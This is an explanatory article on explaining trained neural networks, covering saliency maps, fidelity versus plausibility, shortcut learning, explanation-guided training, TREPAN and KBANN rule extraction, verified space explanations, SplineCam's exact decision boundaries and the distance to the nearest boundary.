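# Explaining trained neural networks by their decision boundaries and by visualisation, and whether the explanations can improve training

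## Explaining a network after it has been trained

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is a description of its behaviour computed after training, with the weights left fixed. People want such explanations because training produces a function that works but no description of how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, dates research on the problem to at least the early 1990s. Since then, researchers have fitted small decision trees to imitate networks, computed where a network's answers change, made pictures of what individual parts of a network respond to, and mapped the pixels that contributed to an answer.

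In *Beyond Explaining*, Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022) observed that people seldom used explanation tools for anything beyond visualisation, and that attempts to improve networks with them were recent. A correct explanation can still be of no help to an engineer. Because a network can also improve when the explanation is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the explanation caused the improvement.

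### A classifier, its weights and its gradient

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, gives each possible answer a score, and picks the answer with the highest score. A feedforward neural network computes these scores through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear function, the extra layers would add nothing, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

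Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training then adjusts every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat many thousands of times.

The same calculus can be applied to the input. With the weights held fixed, we can calculate how quickly the output changes as each input number changes slightly. These slopes, one per input number, make up the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which many explanation methods use as their starting point.

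A toy network with two inputs is enough to show this:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1

The network has two hidden units, which apply ReLU to the inputs x and y respectively, and an output unit that adds their activations and subtracts 1 to give f. The network's answer is "yes" when f is positive and "no" otherwise. At x = 2, y = −1, the hidden activations are 2 and 0, so f = 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and the answer is "yes". ReLU has slope 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so the gradient of f at this point is (1, 0). Raising x by 0.1 therefore raises f by 0.1, and raising y by 0.1 leaves f unchanged. The gradient describes f only near this point, so it doesn't show that raising y to 3 would raise f from 1 to 4.

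ReLU has no derivative at zero because its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Programmers pick a value by convention, and Raschka's *Why is the ReLU function not differentiable at x=0?* lists 0, 1 and 0.5 as the usual choices. The choice seldom matters because its input is rarely exactly zero.

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into linear regions and the network computes a single linear formula in each. In the toy network's four regions, f equals x + y − 1 where both inputs are positive, x − 1 where only x is, y − 1 where only y is, and −1 where neither is. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its two top classes have equal scores, so a small step across it changes the predicted class. For the toy network, the boundary is the line where f = 0.

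The hand-built toy network is easy to read because a person chose its weights, but trained weights are harder to interpret. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* shows this with the rule "if x then y else z" on three true-or-false inputs. A person can build the rule with two hidden units: ReLU(x + y − 1), which is active when x and y are both true, and ReLU(−x + z), which is active when x is false and z is true. A network of the same shape learned the rule to within 1% error after 10,000 passes through the data. Its first hidden unit computed ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74), its second mixed all three inputs, and another training run could have given quite different numbers. According to the chapter, it is difficult to explain why even this network works. The chapter's next example, a modest network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs,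 has about 407,000 weights and biases and labels 97.0% of unseen digits correctly.

### Kinds of explanation, and an objection to all of them

Researchers can explain a trained network without interpreting its weights by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network's answers, and reading that instead. They can also extract the decision boundary itself, either exactly or by sampling points near it. An attribution explains a single answer by giving each part of the input a number for how much it counted towards the output. For an image, the attributions form a saliency map or heatmap, and the simplest version colours each pixel by the size of the gradient there. Feature visualisation shows what a particular unit inside the network responds to, using an image that someone has selected or synthesised.

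Rudin objects that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network perfectly could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs misdescribes it on the other 10%, and a user has no way to know which inputs those are. Even where the predictions agree, the surrogate may use different features from the network. Suppose a network predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the network uses race. Saliency maps show a location in the image but not what the network does with the pixels there. Rudin shows one photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

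Rudin proposes that, where the stakes are high, people should build models that can be read from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim of readability by design needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Researchers had treated attention, a mechanism in language networks that puts a weight on each word, as readable by design until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the network's reasoning.

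### Fidelity and plausibility

Those tests can easily confuse fidelity with plausibility. Fidelity, which many papers call "faithfulness", is how well an explanation matches what the network does, while plausibility is how well it matches what people think the network should rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the network reasoned would not need an explanation. An explanation can also be useful without having fidelity. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false.

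The gap is most harmful when a network has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that can score well at recognising cows by detecting grass, because most photographs of cows contain it, but then fails on a cow at the beach.

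A two-input caricature shows how a heatmap can miss this. Let c, between 0 and 1, measure how cow-like the animal in a photograph is, and let g, between 0 and 2, measure the amount of grass. The network computes

h(c, g) = c − 3·ReLU(1 − g) + 1

and answers "cow" when h is positive. For a cow in a meadow, c = 1 and g = 2, the ReLU is off, h = 2, and the gradient is (1, 0). The heatmap lights up the cow and leaves the grass dark, just as a person would hope. But an empty meadow (c = 0, g = 2) gives h = 1, so the answer is still "cow", and a cow on sand (c = 1, g = 0) gives h = −1, so the answer is "no". With plenty of grass the network always answers "cow", and with none it never does. The gradient is correct about tiny changes: a little more or less grass makes no difference in a meadow. As an account of what the answer rests on, the heatmap is plausible and false.

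Deleting parts of the input exposes the problem. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training methods that use explanations, describes two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the network's output when the highlighted part is removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted part is kept, and it should be small. For the meadow photograph, removing the cow lowers h from 2 to 1 without changing the answer, while keeping only the cow lowers h by 3 and reverses the answer. The heatmap therefore does badly on both measures. These measures are useful because an explanation can fail them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires more generally that any check be able to refute the explanation. It also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating fidelity as a matter of degree, so the result of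 a check is a grade.

The same problem can occur in real networks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-pubertal children in a training set and trained a network to classify bone age. They counted a network as dependent on the tag only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They then compared the dependent network's heatmaps with those of a sound network, using X-rays without the tag. For guided backpropagation, a popular method, the average similarity was 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. The three other methods gave 0.35 to 0.39, so their maps did differ, but a heatmap cannot mark a tag that is absent from the image, so the maps would have given little help to a person who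 did not already suspect the tag.

### Routes from an explanation back into training

Even after a good explanation exposes a fault, a person or an automated method still has to change the network. In *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, Samek (2024) separates revealing a fault from revising the model, and lists where an explanation can be used: in the training data, the intermediate features, the loss and the gradients.

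The oldest way of using explanations to improve training relies on a person to interpret them. An engineer studies pictures of what the units respond to, decides that a layer is badly designed, changes the architecture and trains the network again. The training computation does not use the explanation, so the benefit depends on the engineer's diagnosis and on whether the redesign would have been a good idea anyway.

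A person can also change the data, either by correcting labels that an explanation has made look suspicious or by adding examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. An engineer can use a rationale mask, a human annotation of which parts of an input should matter, to remove the background and train on the object alone. Gao and colleagues describe a variant in which the user edits the rules of a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network, and the edits correct the network's answers or its training examples.

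A third possibility is to put the explanation into the loss. Gao and colleagues write the general form as

total loss = L_pred + α·L_exp + β·Ω

where L_pred is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, L_exp is a penalty for explanations that disagree with the rationale mask, and Ω rewards some general property such as explanations that involve few features. The numbers α and β set how much the extra terms count. Gradient descent has to pass through the explanation, so the explanation must itself be differentiable, which favours gradients and their relatives. The masks bring their own difficulties. A mask usually marks each pixel yes or no while an attribution varies continuously, and annotators draw coarse outlines that miss parts of the object or take in parts of the background.

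Methods that use explanations or rationale masks to shape the loss or the training inputs are usually called explanation-guided training. The term covers both penalties on L_exp, which act on the network's explanations, and training on masked images, which uses the annotator's knowledge and never computes an explanation. If training on masked images helps, the improvement comes from the mask.

The last approach uses the network's activations. A researcher can take examples with and without an artefact, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, and find the direction in a layer's activations that separates them. Samek describes one method that suppresses the signal along that direction without retraining the network, and another that retrains the network until the artefact stops affecting its answers. A probe, which is a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations, can also supply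 a reward during training, so that training also optimises the network's internal state.

### What would count as an improvement

The obvious criterion, accuracy on test data set aside at random before training, cannot detect a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on randomly reserved test pictures, which followed the same pattern. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify by location. A pneumonia classifier likewise did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals, because it had learned to recognise the hospital and use that hospital's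 pneumonia rate.

So a second criterion is accuracy after the shortcut stops predicting the label. In one version of the data in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) place a coloured square in the corner of each picture, and its colour tends to match the class. One test set keeps that relation and another assigns colours at random. When a network stops using the shortcut, its accuracy can rise on the second set but fall on the first, where the shortcut had helped it. A real repair may therefore slightly reduce ordinary accuracy.

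A third criterion is labelling effort. Samek lists learning from fewer labelled examples as a possible goal, along with faster training and better treatment of rare classes. Any count of labelling effort should include drawing the masks, since a radiologist who outlines a lesion on every scan does more work than one who only records a diagnosis. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) lists better interpretability as a goal alongside better generalisation. Better interpretability is harder to accept as evidence of improvement when the loss rewards explanations for looking right, because the explanations can then become more plausible without any change in what the network relies on.

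Each of these gains needs to be compared with the same network trained without the explanation, and sometimes also with the network trained on irrelevant or random explanations. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined networks that answer questions about pictures, using a test designed to defeat guessing from the question alone. The plain network answered 40.1% correctly. Two methods that trained it to be sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant raised this to 48.2% and 49.1%. When Shrestha and colleagues inverted the annotations, so that training favoured the irrelevant regions, the same methods scored 48.0% and 49.2%. Random regions gave 48.1% and 49.1%. The gain of eight or nine points therefore came from the extra penalty used in training rather than the content of the explanations, which a comparison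 with the plain network alone would not have shown.

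## Extracting a decision tree by questioning a network (TREPAN)

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. The result of each test decides which test comes next, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the class. Most people can follow a small tree, so trees are an obvious choice of surrogate. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree to imitate a trained network. TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, so it also works on any other classifier that can label inputs.

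### Growing the tree

Ordinary tree-learning algorithms divide the training examples at every test, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few examples. TREPAN instead uses the network as an oracle, which can label as many inputs as the algorithm needs. The network first relabels the training examples, because the tree should copy the network rather than the data. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach a node, TREPAN generates enough new inputs to make up the difference before choosing the test there. It draws a random value for every feature of each new input, within the limits set by the earlier tests on the path, and the network labels the result.

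TREPAN draws each feature's random values from that feature's distribution in the training data, independently of the other features. A tree extracted from a medical network could therefore learn partly from artificial patients with combinations of age and test results that no real patient has had. The network's answers for these patients may matter little to a doctor.

Many algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node with the largest value of

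f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. It comes ahead of a node with 10% of the inputs and 70% agreement, which scores 0.03. This makes good use of a small tree, but it puts off rare inputs. A node with 1% of the inputs can score at most 0.01, even if the tree is wrong about all of them.

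Each test has the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". Suppose a network takes three yes-or-no symptoms, a, b and c, and answers "ill" when at least two are present. It answers "ill" for four of the eight possible combinations, which we assume are equally common, and "well" for the other four. TREPAN starts from the best test on a single feature. All three are equally good here, so suppose it starts with a. It then tries adding a condition, either leaving m alone or raising it by one, and keeps a change that improves the gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the class divided by the uncertainty in the test's own outcome. The gain ratio reaches 1 when a test separates two classes perfectly.

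| Test | Inputs that pass | Inputs that fail | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 ill, 1 well | 1 ill, 3 well | 0.19 |
| 1 of {a, b} | 4 ill, 2 well | 0 ill, 2 well | 0.38 |
| 2 of {a, b} | 2 ill, 0 well | 2 ill, 4 well | 0.38 |
| 2 of {a, b, c} | 4 ill, 0 well | 0 ill, 4 well | 1 |

TREPAN can extend either of the two-condition tests to "2 of {a, b, c}", which reproduces the network exactly. A tree that tests one symptom at a time needs five tests to do the same.

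A branch stops growing when the network gives the same answer for about 95% or more of the inputs that reach it. Craven and Shavlik also capped every tree at 15 tests to keep it readable.

### How well the trees did

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on records of 303 heart patients, the votes of 435 members of the US Congress, and two sets of DNA sequences. One DNA task was to recognise promoters, the short stretches that start the expression of a gene, and the other was to recognise regions that code for proteins. The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik learned trees directly from the data with C4.5, which tests one feature at a time, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n tests. The figures are percentages of test examples.

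| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6 | 83.5 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees beat the directly learned ones on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests. For protein coding, C4.5's tree had 155 tests, while TREPAN's had 10 tests containing 36 conditions in total. But on promoters, TREPAN's tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

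The network was more accurate than its tree every time, by 1.4 to 3 points. TREPAN produced a better readable model and did not change the network.

On promoters, the tree agreed with the correct labels more often than with the network. Because the task has only two classes, we can calculate how their errors overlapped. For every 100 sequences, the network made about nine mistakes. The tree repeated only about four of these and made nearly nine others. It therefore classified promoters fairly well but was a poor guide to the network's mistakes.

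### KBANN: putting rules in and taking them out

A few years earlier, Towell and Shavlik had developed KBANN, a system that turns hand-written rules into a network, trains the network on examples, and then extracts a corrected set of rules.

Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* describes how KBANN builds rules into a network. For the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", KBANN creates a unit with a weight of 4 on each of B, C and D, a weight of −4 on E, and a threshold of 10. When the rule's conditions hold, the weighted sum is 12 and the unit switches on. If E is true or any of B, C or D is false, the sum is at most 8 and the unit stays off. KBANN then adds connections with weights near zero, so that training can use features the rules left out.

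Getting rules back out of a network relies on its units staying close to their original meaning. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. After training, three of its weights are close to 6.1 and four are close to 1.1. The method groups similar weights and replaces each with the group's average. One large weight and all four small ones then add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large weights add up to 12.2, which is above it. The small weights therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and the unit becomes "2 of {A, C, F}", where A, C and F are the inputs with large weights.

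Putting rules into a network helped most when examples were scarce. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary network on both promoters and splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. The advantage fell to about four points with the largest promoter training set. With the largest splice-junction set, KBANN did two points worse, perhaps because the rules kept the network from finding a better solution. Towell and Shavlik also built networks with the same units and connections but random starting weights, and these did worse on new promoter examples than the full KBANN networks. So part of the gain came from the content of the rules, which people had taken from the biological literature, not from an explanation of a trained network.

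Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks on new examples, and slightly more accurate in some tests. They attribute this to pruning, since extraction discards small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks matched the rules at recognising promoters.

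The extracted rules showed that the network had learned to ignore the rules on "conformation", which describe the twist of the DNA. A system that revised the rules without a neural network also dropped the conformation rules, so the change probably reflected the data and not the extraction method.

Fidelity was much lower on examples the network got wrong. Across all training examples, the rules agreed with the network 93% of the time for splice junctions and 99% for promoters. Where the network was wrong, agreement fell to 31% and 10%. These lower figures rest on few cases, because the networks made few mistakes in training, but TREPAN's promoter tree had a similar weakness on test data. A high average can hide this weakness because both models get most inputs right.

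### Why deep networks are harder to copy

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that most of the methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Methods that extract rules unit by unit have 2ⁿ combinations to search for a unit with n on-or-off inputs, or about a million for 20 inputs. Limiting the search helps only partly. Towell and Shavlik mention an early method that allowed just four conditions per rule and still produced over 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

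Unit-by-unit methods also assume that each hidden unit is either on or off and stands for a meaningful concept. Networks usually spread a concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, so a rule for a single unit may not mean much. These methods can also be slow on deep networks. DeepRED fits decision trees to the units layer by layer and merges the results, and its run time grows exponentially with the number of layers.

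TREPAN avoids these problems by using only the network's outputs, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider methods of this type the most suitable for deep networks. But a sloping decision boundary can still require a large tree. The toy network from the previous section, f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1, classifies a point as "yes" when x + y > 1, so its boundary is a sloping line. A tree that compares one input at a time with a threshold can only draw horizontal and vertical edges, so it has to approximate the slope with a staircase, even if it combines these comparisons in m-of-n tests. If the tree cuts the square into k equal vertical strips, with one threshold on y in each, its classification differs from the network's on 1/(4k) of the square. It therefore needs 25 strips and 49 tests for 99% fidelity, and 250 strips and 499 tests for 99.9%.

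That example involves only one straight line and two inputs. A deep network's boundary can have many pieces, each depending on hundreds of inputs, and a tree small enough to read will miss most of them. Some researchers therefore use a local surrogate. LORE, for instance, generates inputs similar to the one being explained, labels them with the network, and fits a small tree to those alone. The tree may be faithful near that input, but it doesn't explain the network's behaviour elsewhere.

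### Regions with a guarantee

Instead of covering every input and getting some wrong, an explanation can cover part of the input space and be right about all of it. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define a space explanation of a class c as a logical formula φ such that

for every input x, if φ(x) is true then the network puts x in class c

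For the toy network, "x > 1" is a space explanation of "yes", because ReLU(y) is never negative and so cannot bring f back below zero. Another is "x + y > 1", which expresses a relation between the two inputs that separate limits on x and y could not.

Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas by writing the whole network as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and adding the constraint that the answer is not c. They then fix the inputs to the values of an example that the network puts in class c. The constraints now contradict each other, and an automated solver proves it. A technique called Craig interpolation extracts from the proof a looser condition on the inputs that still produces the contradiction, so every input that meets this condition must also be in class c. For the example x = 2, y = −1 in the toy network, the proof might need only the fact that x is greater than 1, and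 the condition would then not restrict y.

Rudin's claim that every explanation must be wrong somewhere doesn't hold for a region like this. The price is that the formula covers only part of the input space and can be hard to read. Labbaf and colleagues tested three small networks:

- A heart-attack classifier with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units took 0.04 seconds per patient. The formulas typically had 51 inequalities, and exhaustive simplification could reduce them to about four in 17 seconds.
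- An obesity classifier with 15 inputs and hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units took about 0.3 seconds per person.
- A classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and one layer of 200 hidden units took about 10 seconds per image. Most settings gave 209 inequalities, and one gave over 67,000.

Exhaustive simplification did not finish within two hours on the obesity and digit networks. Run times also rose steeply when Labbaf and colleagues increased the number of hidden layers from one to four. They leave convolutional networks, a common type for images, to future work. The method therefore suits small networks for medical or financial tables much better than modern image classifiers.

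### Rudin's objection and the use of imperfect surrogates

Rudin's objection from the previous section applies to TREPAN's trees, because a perfect copy could replace the network and an imperfect one can't be trusted. Keeping both also means troubleshooting two models instead of one. Rudin would prefer to call surrogates "summaries of predictions", since they show how the network's answers vary with the features but not how it computes them.

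Rudin's example of a surrogate that wrongly suggests a model depends on race may have a real counterpart in COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that race may be related to its scores only through age and criminal history.

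A defender of surrogates can answer that an explanation may be useful even if nobody trusts it, because an engineer can treat a rule in the tree as a guess and check it on the network. If the tree tests race, the engineer can change the recorded race for a few hundred people, keep everything else the same, and see whether the network's outputs change. If they don't, the rule was wrong, and the check took little work. Used this way, the tree only has to lead to a worthwhile experiment fairly often. The engineer needs access to the network, which outsiders may not have if the system is proprietary.

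This reply is stronger for a network's general behaviour than for its mistakes. Debugging often starts from a wrong answer, and Towell and Shavlik's rules matched their networks least when the networks were wrong. TREPAN also leaves rare inputs until last, so a fault that affects one patient in 200 may never show up in a tree of 15 tests.

Rudin prefers to learn a readable model directly from the data. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees outperformed directly learned ones, which seems to count against this approach. But those direct methods date from the early 1990s, and Rudin objects to judging readable models by old algorithms. CORELS, a newer method, searches for provably optimal lists of if-then rules. One list it found, with three rules about age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

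Rudin has kept to this position. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin recalls working on New York's power grid, where a black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out errors in the models and the data, and accuracy rose above that of any of the black boxes. Rudin and collaborators have since proved that, under fairly general conditions, noise in the data lets simple models perform as well as complex ones. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research and analytics, reports that Rudin made a similar argument in a keynote that April, saying that where many models are equally accurate, people can choose a readable one.

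Rudin does accept black boxes where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check the output, as when a doctor corrects a computer-drawn outline of an organ. But Rudin told AIhub that researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such a model. Nobody can yet follow the advice to build a readable model instead of a large language model.

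## Computing a network's exact decision boundary (SplineCam)

A decision tree usually only approximates the boundary of the network it imitates. We can calculate the boundary of a ReLU network exactly, because it is flat inside each linear region, but this is difficult for a large network because it has an enormous number of regions. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) finds all the regions, and the boundary, on a two-dimensional slice through the input space.

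### Why the boundary has flat pieces

At any given input, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 if the unit is on (its weighted sum is positive), or by 0 if it is off. Take a network with one hidden layer. Let W and b be the hidden layer's weights and biases, let v and c be those of the output unit, and let D be a diagonal matrix that holds the ones and zeros. Then

f(x) = v·D(Wx + b) + c = (v·DW)x + (v·Db + c)

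As long as D stays the same, this formula is affine, meaning that it multiplies x by fixed slopes and adds a constant. A small change to x usually leaves every unit on the same side of zero, so D doesn't change. The inputs that share a D form a region with flat sides, because each unit switches on or off where a linear expression equals zero. A deeper network has one weight matrix and one D for each layer, but multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix, so each region still has one affine formula.

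The answer changes where f(x) = 0. Inside a region this is a linear equation, so its solutions form a flat piece: part of a line if the network has two inputs, of a plane if it has three, and of a hyperplane (the higher-dimensional equivalent) if it has more. With more than two classes, the difference between the top two scores replaces f.

The toy network f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1 has four regions, and we can solve f = 0 in each.

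| Region | Formula for f | Boundary inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| x and y both positive | x + y − 1 | x + y = 1, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) |
| only x positive | x − 1 | x = 1, straight down from (1, 0) |
| only y positive | y − 1 | y = 1, straight left from (0, 1) |
| both negative | −1 | none, because −1 is never 0 |

The three pieces join into one bent line. It runs in from the left along y = 1, turns by 45 degrees at (0, 1), slopes down to (1, 0), turns by another 45 degrees and continues straight down. Both bends lie where a hidden unit switches on or off. If we plot the two hidden activations instead of the inputs, the boundary is the straight line where they add up to 1. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the boundary of a deep network in the same way, as a single hyperplane in the space of the last hidden layer's activations. In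 the input space, the boundary folds wherever it meets the switching surface of an earlier unit.

Each flat piece is easy to handle, and *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) attributes all the difficulty of checking a ReLU network to the number of regions and how their pieces fit together. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same geometry to explain networks that control a system. Within one region, each output is a linear function of the input, and the network takes the action with the highest output.

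### How SplineCam draws a slice

An image of 64 × 64 pixels has at least 4,096 input numbers, and nobody could list all the regions in a space of that size. SplineCam therefore works on a flat, two-dimensional slice, such as the plane through three chosen images. Every point on that plane is a weighted mixture of the three.

1. The user marks out a polygon on the slice.
2. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line in the slice. SplineCam calculates where these lines cross one another and the polygon's edges.
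3. The crossings and the segments between them form a network of paths. To find the cells, SplineCam starts at one segment, searches for the shortest loop back to it, and repeats this for every segment it meets. A segment inside the polygon borders two cells, so the program follows it once in each direction.
4. Inside each cell, the first layer reduces to one affine formula. SplineCam substitutes this formula into the equation of every second-layer unit, which gives straight lines across the cell, and cuts the cell along them.
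5. The program repeats this for each later layer, and finally draws the line in each cell where the output is zero.

In the toy network, the lines x = 0 and y = 0 divide the input plane into four cells. In the cell where both inputs are positive, the output is zero along the line x + y = 1. That line extends beyond the cell, and SplineCam keeps only the part inside.

The number of cells can grow with the square of the number of lines, so a thousand lines can cut a polygon into as many as 500,501 cells. For an untrained network with one layer of 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, Humayun and colleagues found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. Three slices through a trained classifier of cat photographs each had 60,000 to 120,000 regions and took 5 to 14 minutes. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, took about 7 minutes per 1,000 regions, roughly 400 times as long per region as the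 one-layer network. The computer had eight graphics processors.

The exact result for VGG16 describes a modified version of the network. The standard VGG16 uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The theory covers max-pooling, but Humayun and colleagues replaced those layers with simpler ones. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists the lack of max-pooling and the restriction to two dimensions as notable limitations of the program. Balestriero and colleagues say their analysis does not fully cover transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

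In *SkelEx and BoundEx*, Pukowski and Lu (2023) calculated exact boundaries without taking a slice. SkelEx works through the layers and records the corners of every linear region and each unit's value there. BoundEx then compares the class scores within each region and draws the boundary where the top two are equal. Storing the corners is practical only for networks with very few inputs, because a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. For a small digit image with 784 pixels, that number has 237 digits. They tested the method only on two-dimensional data. Their drawings show many regions that play no part in the boundary, which means much of the structure the network had learned made no difference to its answers.

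### What the slices showed

Humayun and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took points from the boundary between "2" and "3". Each point on the slice is an image, so they could look at images that the network scored equally as a 2 and a 3. Some were plainly 3s, which means the boundary ran too far into the 3s, and one real 3 in the slice lay on the wrong side of it. In a second network, trained on pictures of clothing, the images on the boundary between "top" and "trouser" had features of both, which Humayun and colleagues took as a sign of a good boundary.

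The clothing result is weak evidence, because a mixture of a top and a pair of trousers will look like both whatever network we use. The network determines only the proportions at which the answer changes. The digit result is more informative, because the images that looked like plain 3s show that the network's answer changed at the wrong proportions.

Researchers can also use slices to compare network designs. On the same MNIST slice, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional network with 39,780 had 8,814. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each set of weights cuts the input space many times.

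### The nearest boundary and adversarial examples

A slice shows true distances, unlike the two-dimensional maps of whole datasets in the next section, which must distort them. But it can easily miss the nearest part of the boundary. Suppose the boundary near an image of n numbers is flat and lies at distance d. On a random two-dimensional slice through the image, the boundary will typically appear at a distance of about d × √(n/2). An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072 and the boundary typically appears about 39 times as far away as it is.

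Humayun and colleagues found that the average region size varied little between 20 random slices through the same image, so one slice may be enough to estimate that average. But a random slice will almost never contain the boundary point nearest the image, because that point lies in one particular direction.

That direction matters because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. An alteration changes the classifier's answer only if it moves the input across the decision boundary, so the distance from the input to the nearest boundary point is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the answer.

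Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, searched for this point directly. For an image x, they solved

minimise ‖p − x‖, subject to the two classes having equal scores at p

and named the solution p the closest "flip point". Their network told ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarise each picture, and its units had a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. The search works for any architecture, and their companion paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), reports times of under a second per CIFAR-10 image on a laptop. The solution lies on the boundary, but the search can settle on a point that is not the closest. Several different algorithms almost always agreed, which gives some reassurance.

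Other researchers had estimated the distance to the boundary by dividing the output by the gradient's length. In the toy network, this estimate is too small at the point (2, 0.1). There, f = 1.1 and the gradient is (1, 1), with length 1.41, so the estimate is 0.78. This is the distance to the line x + y = 1, but the boundary bends away from that line at (1, 0). That corner is the nearest point on the boundary, at a distance of 1.005.

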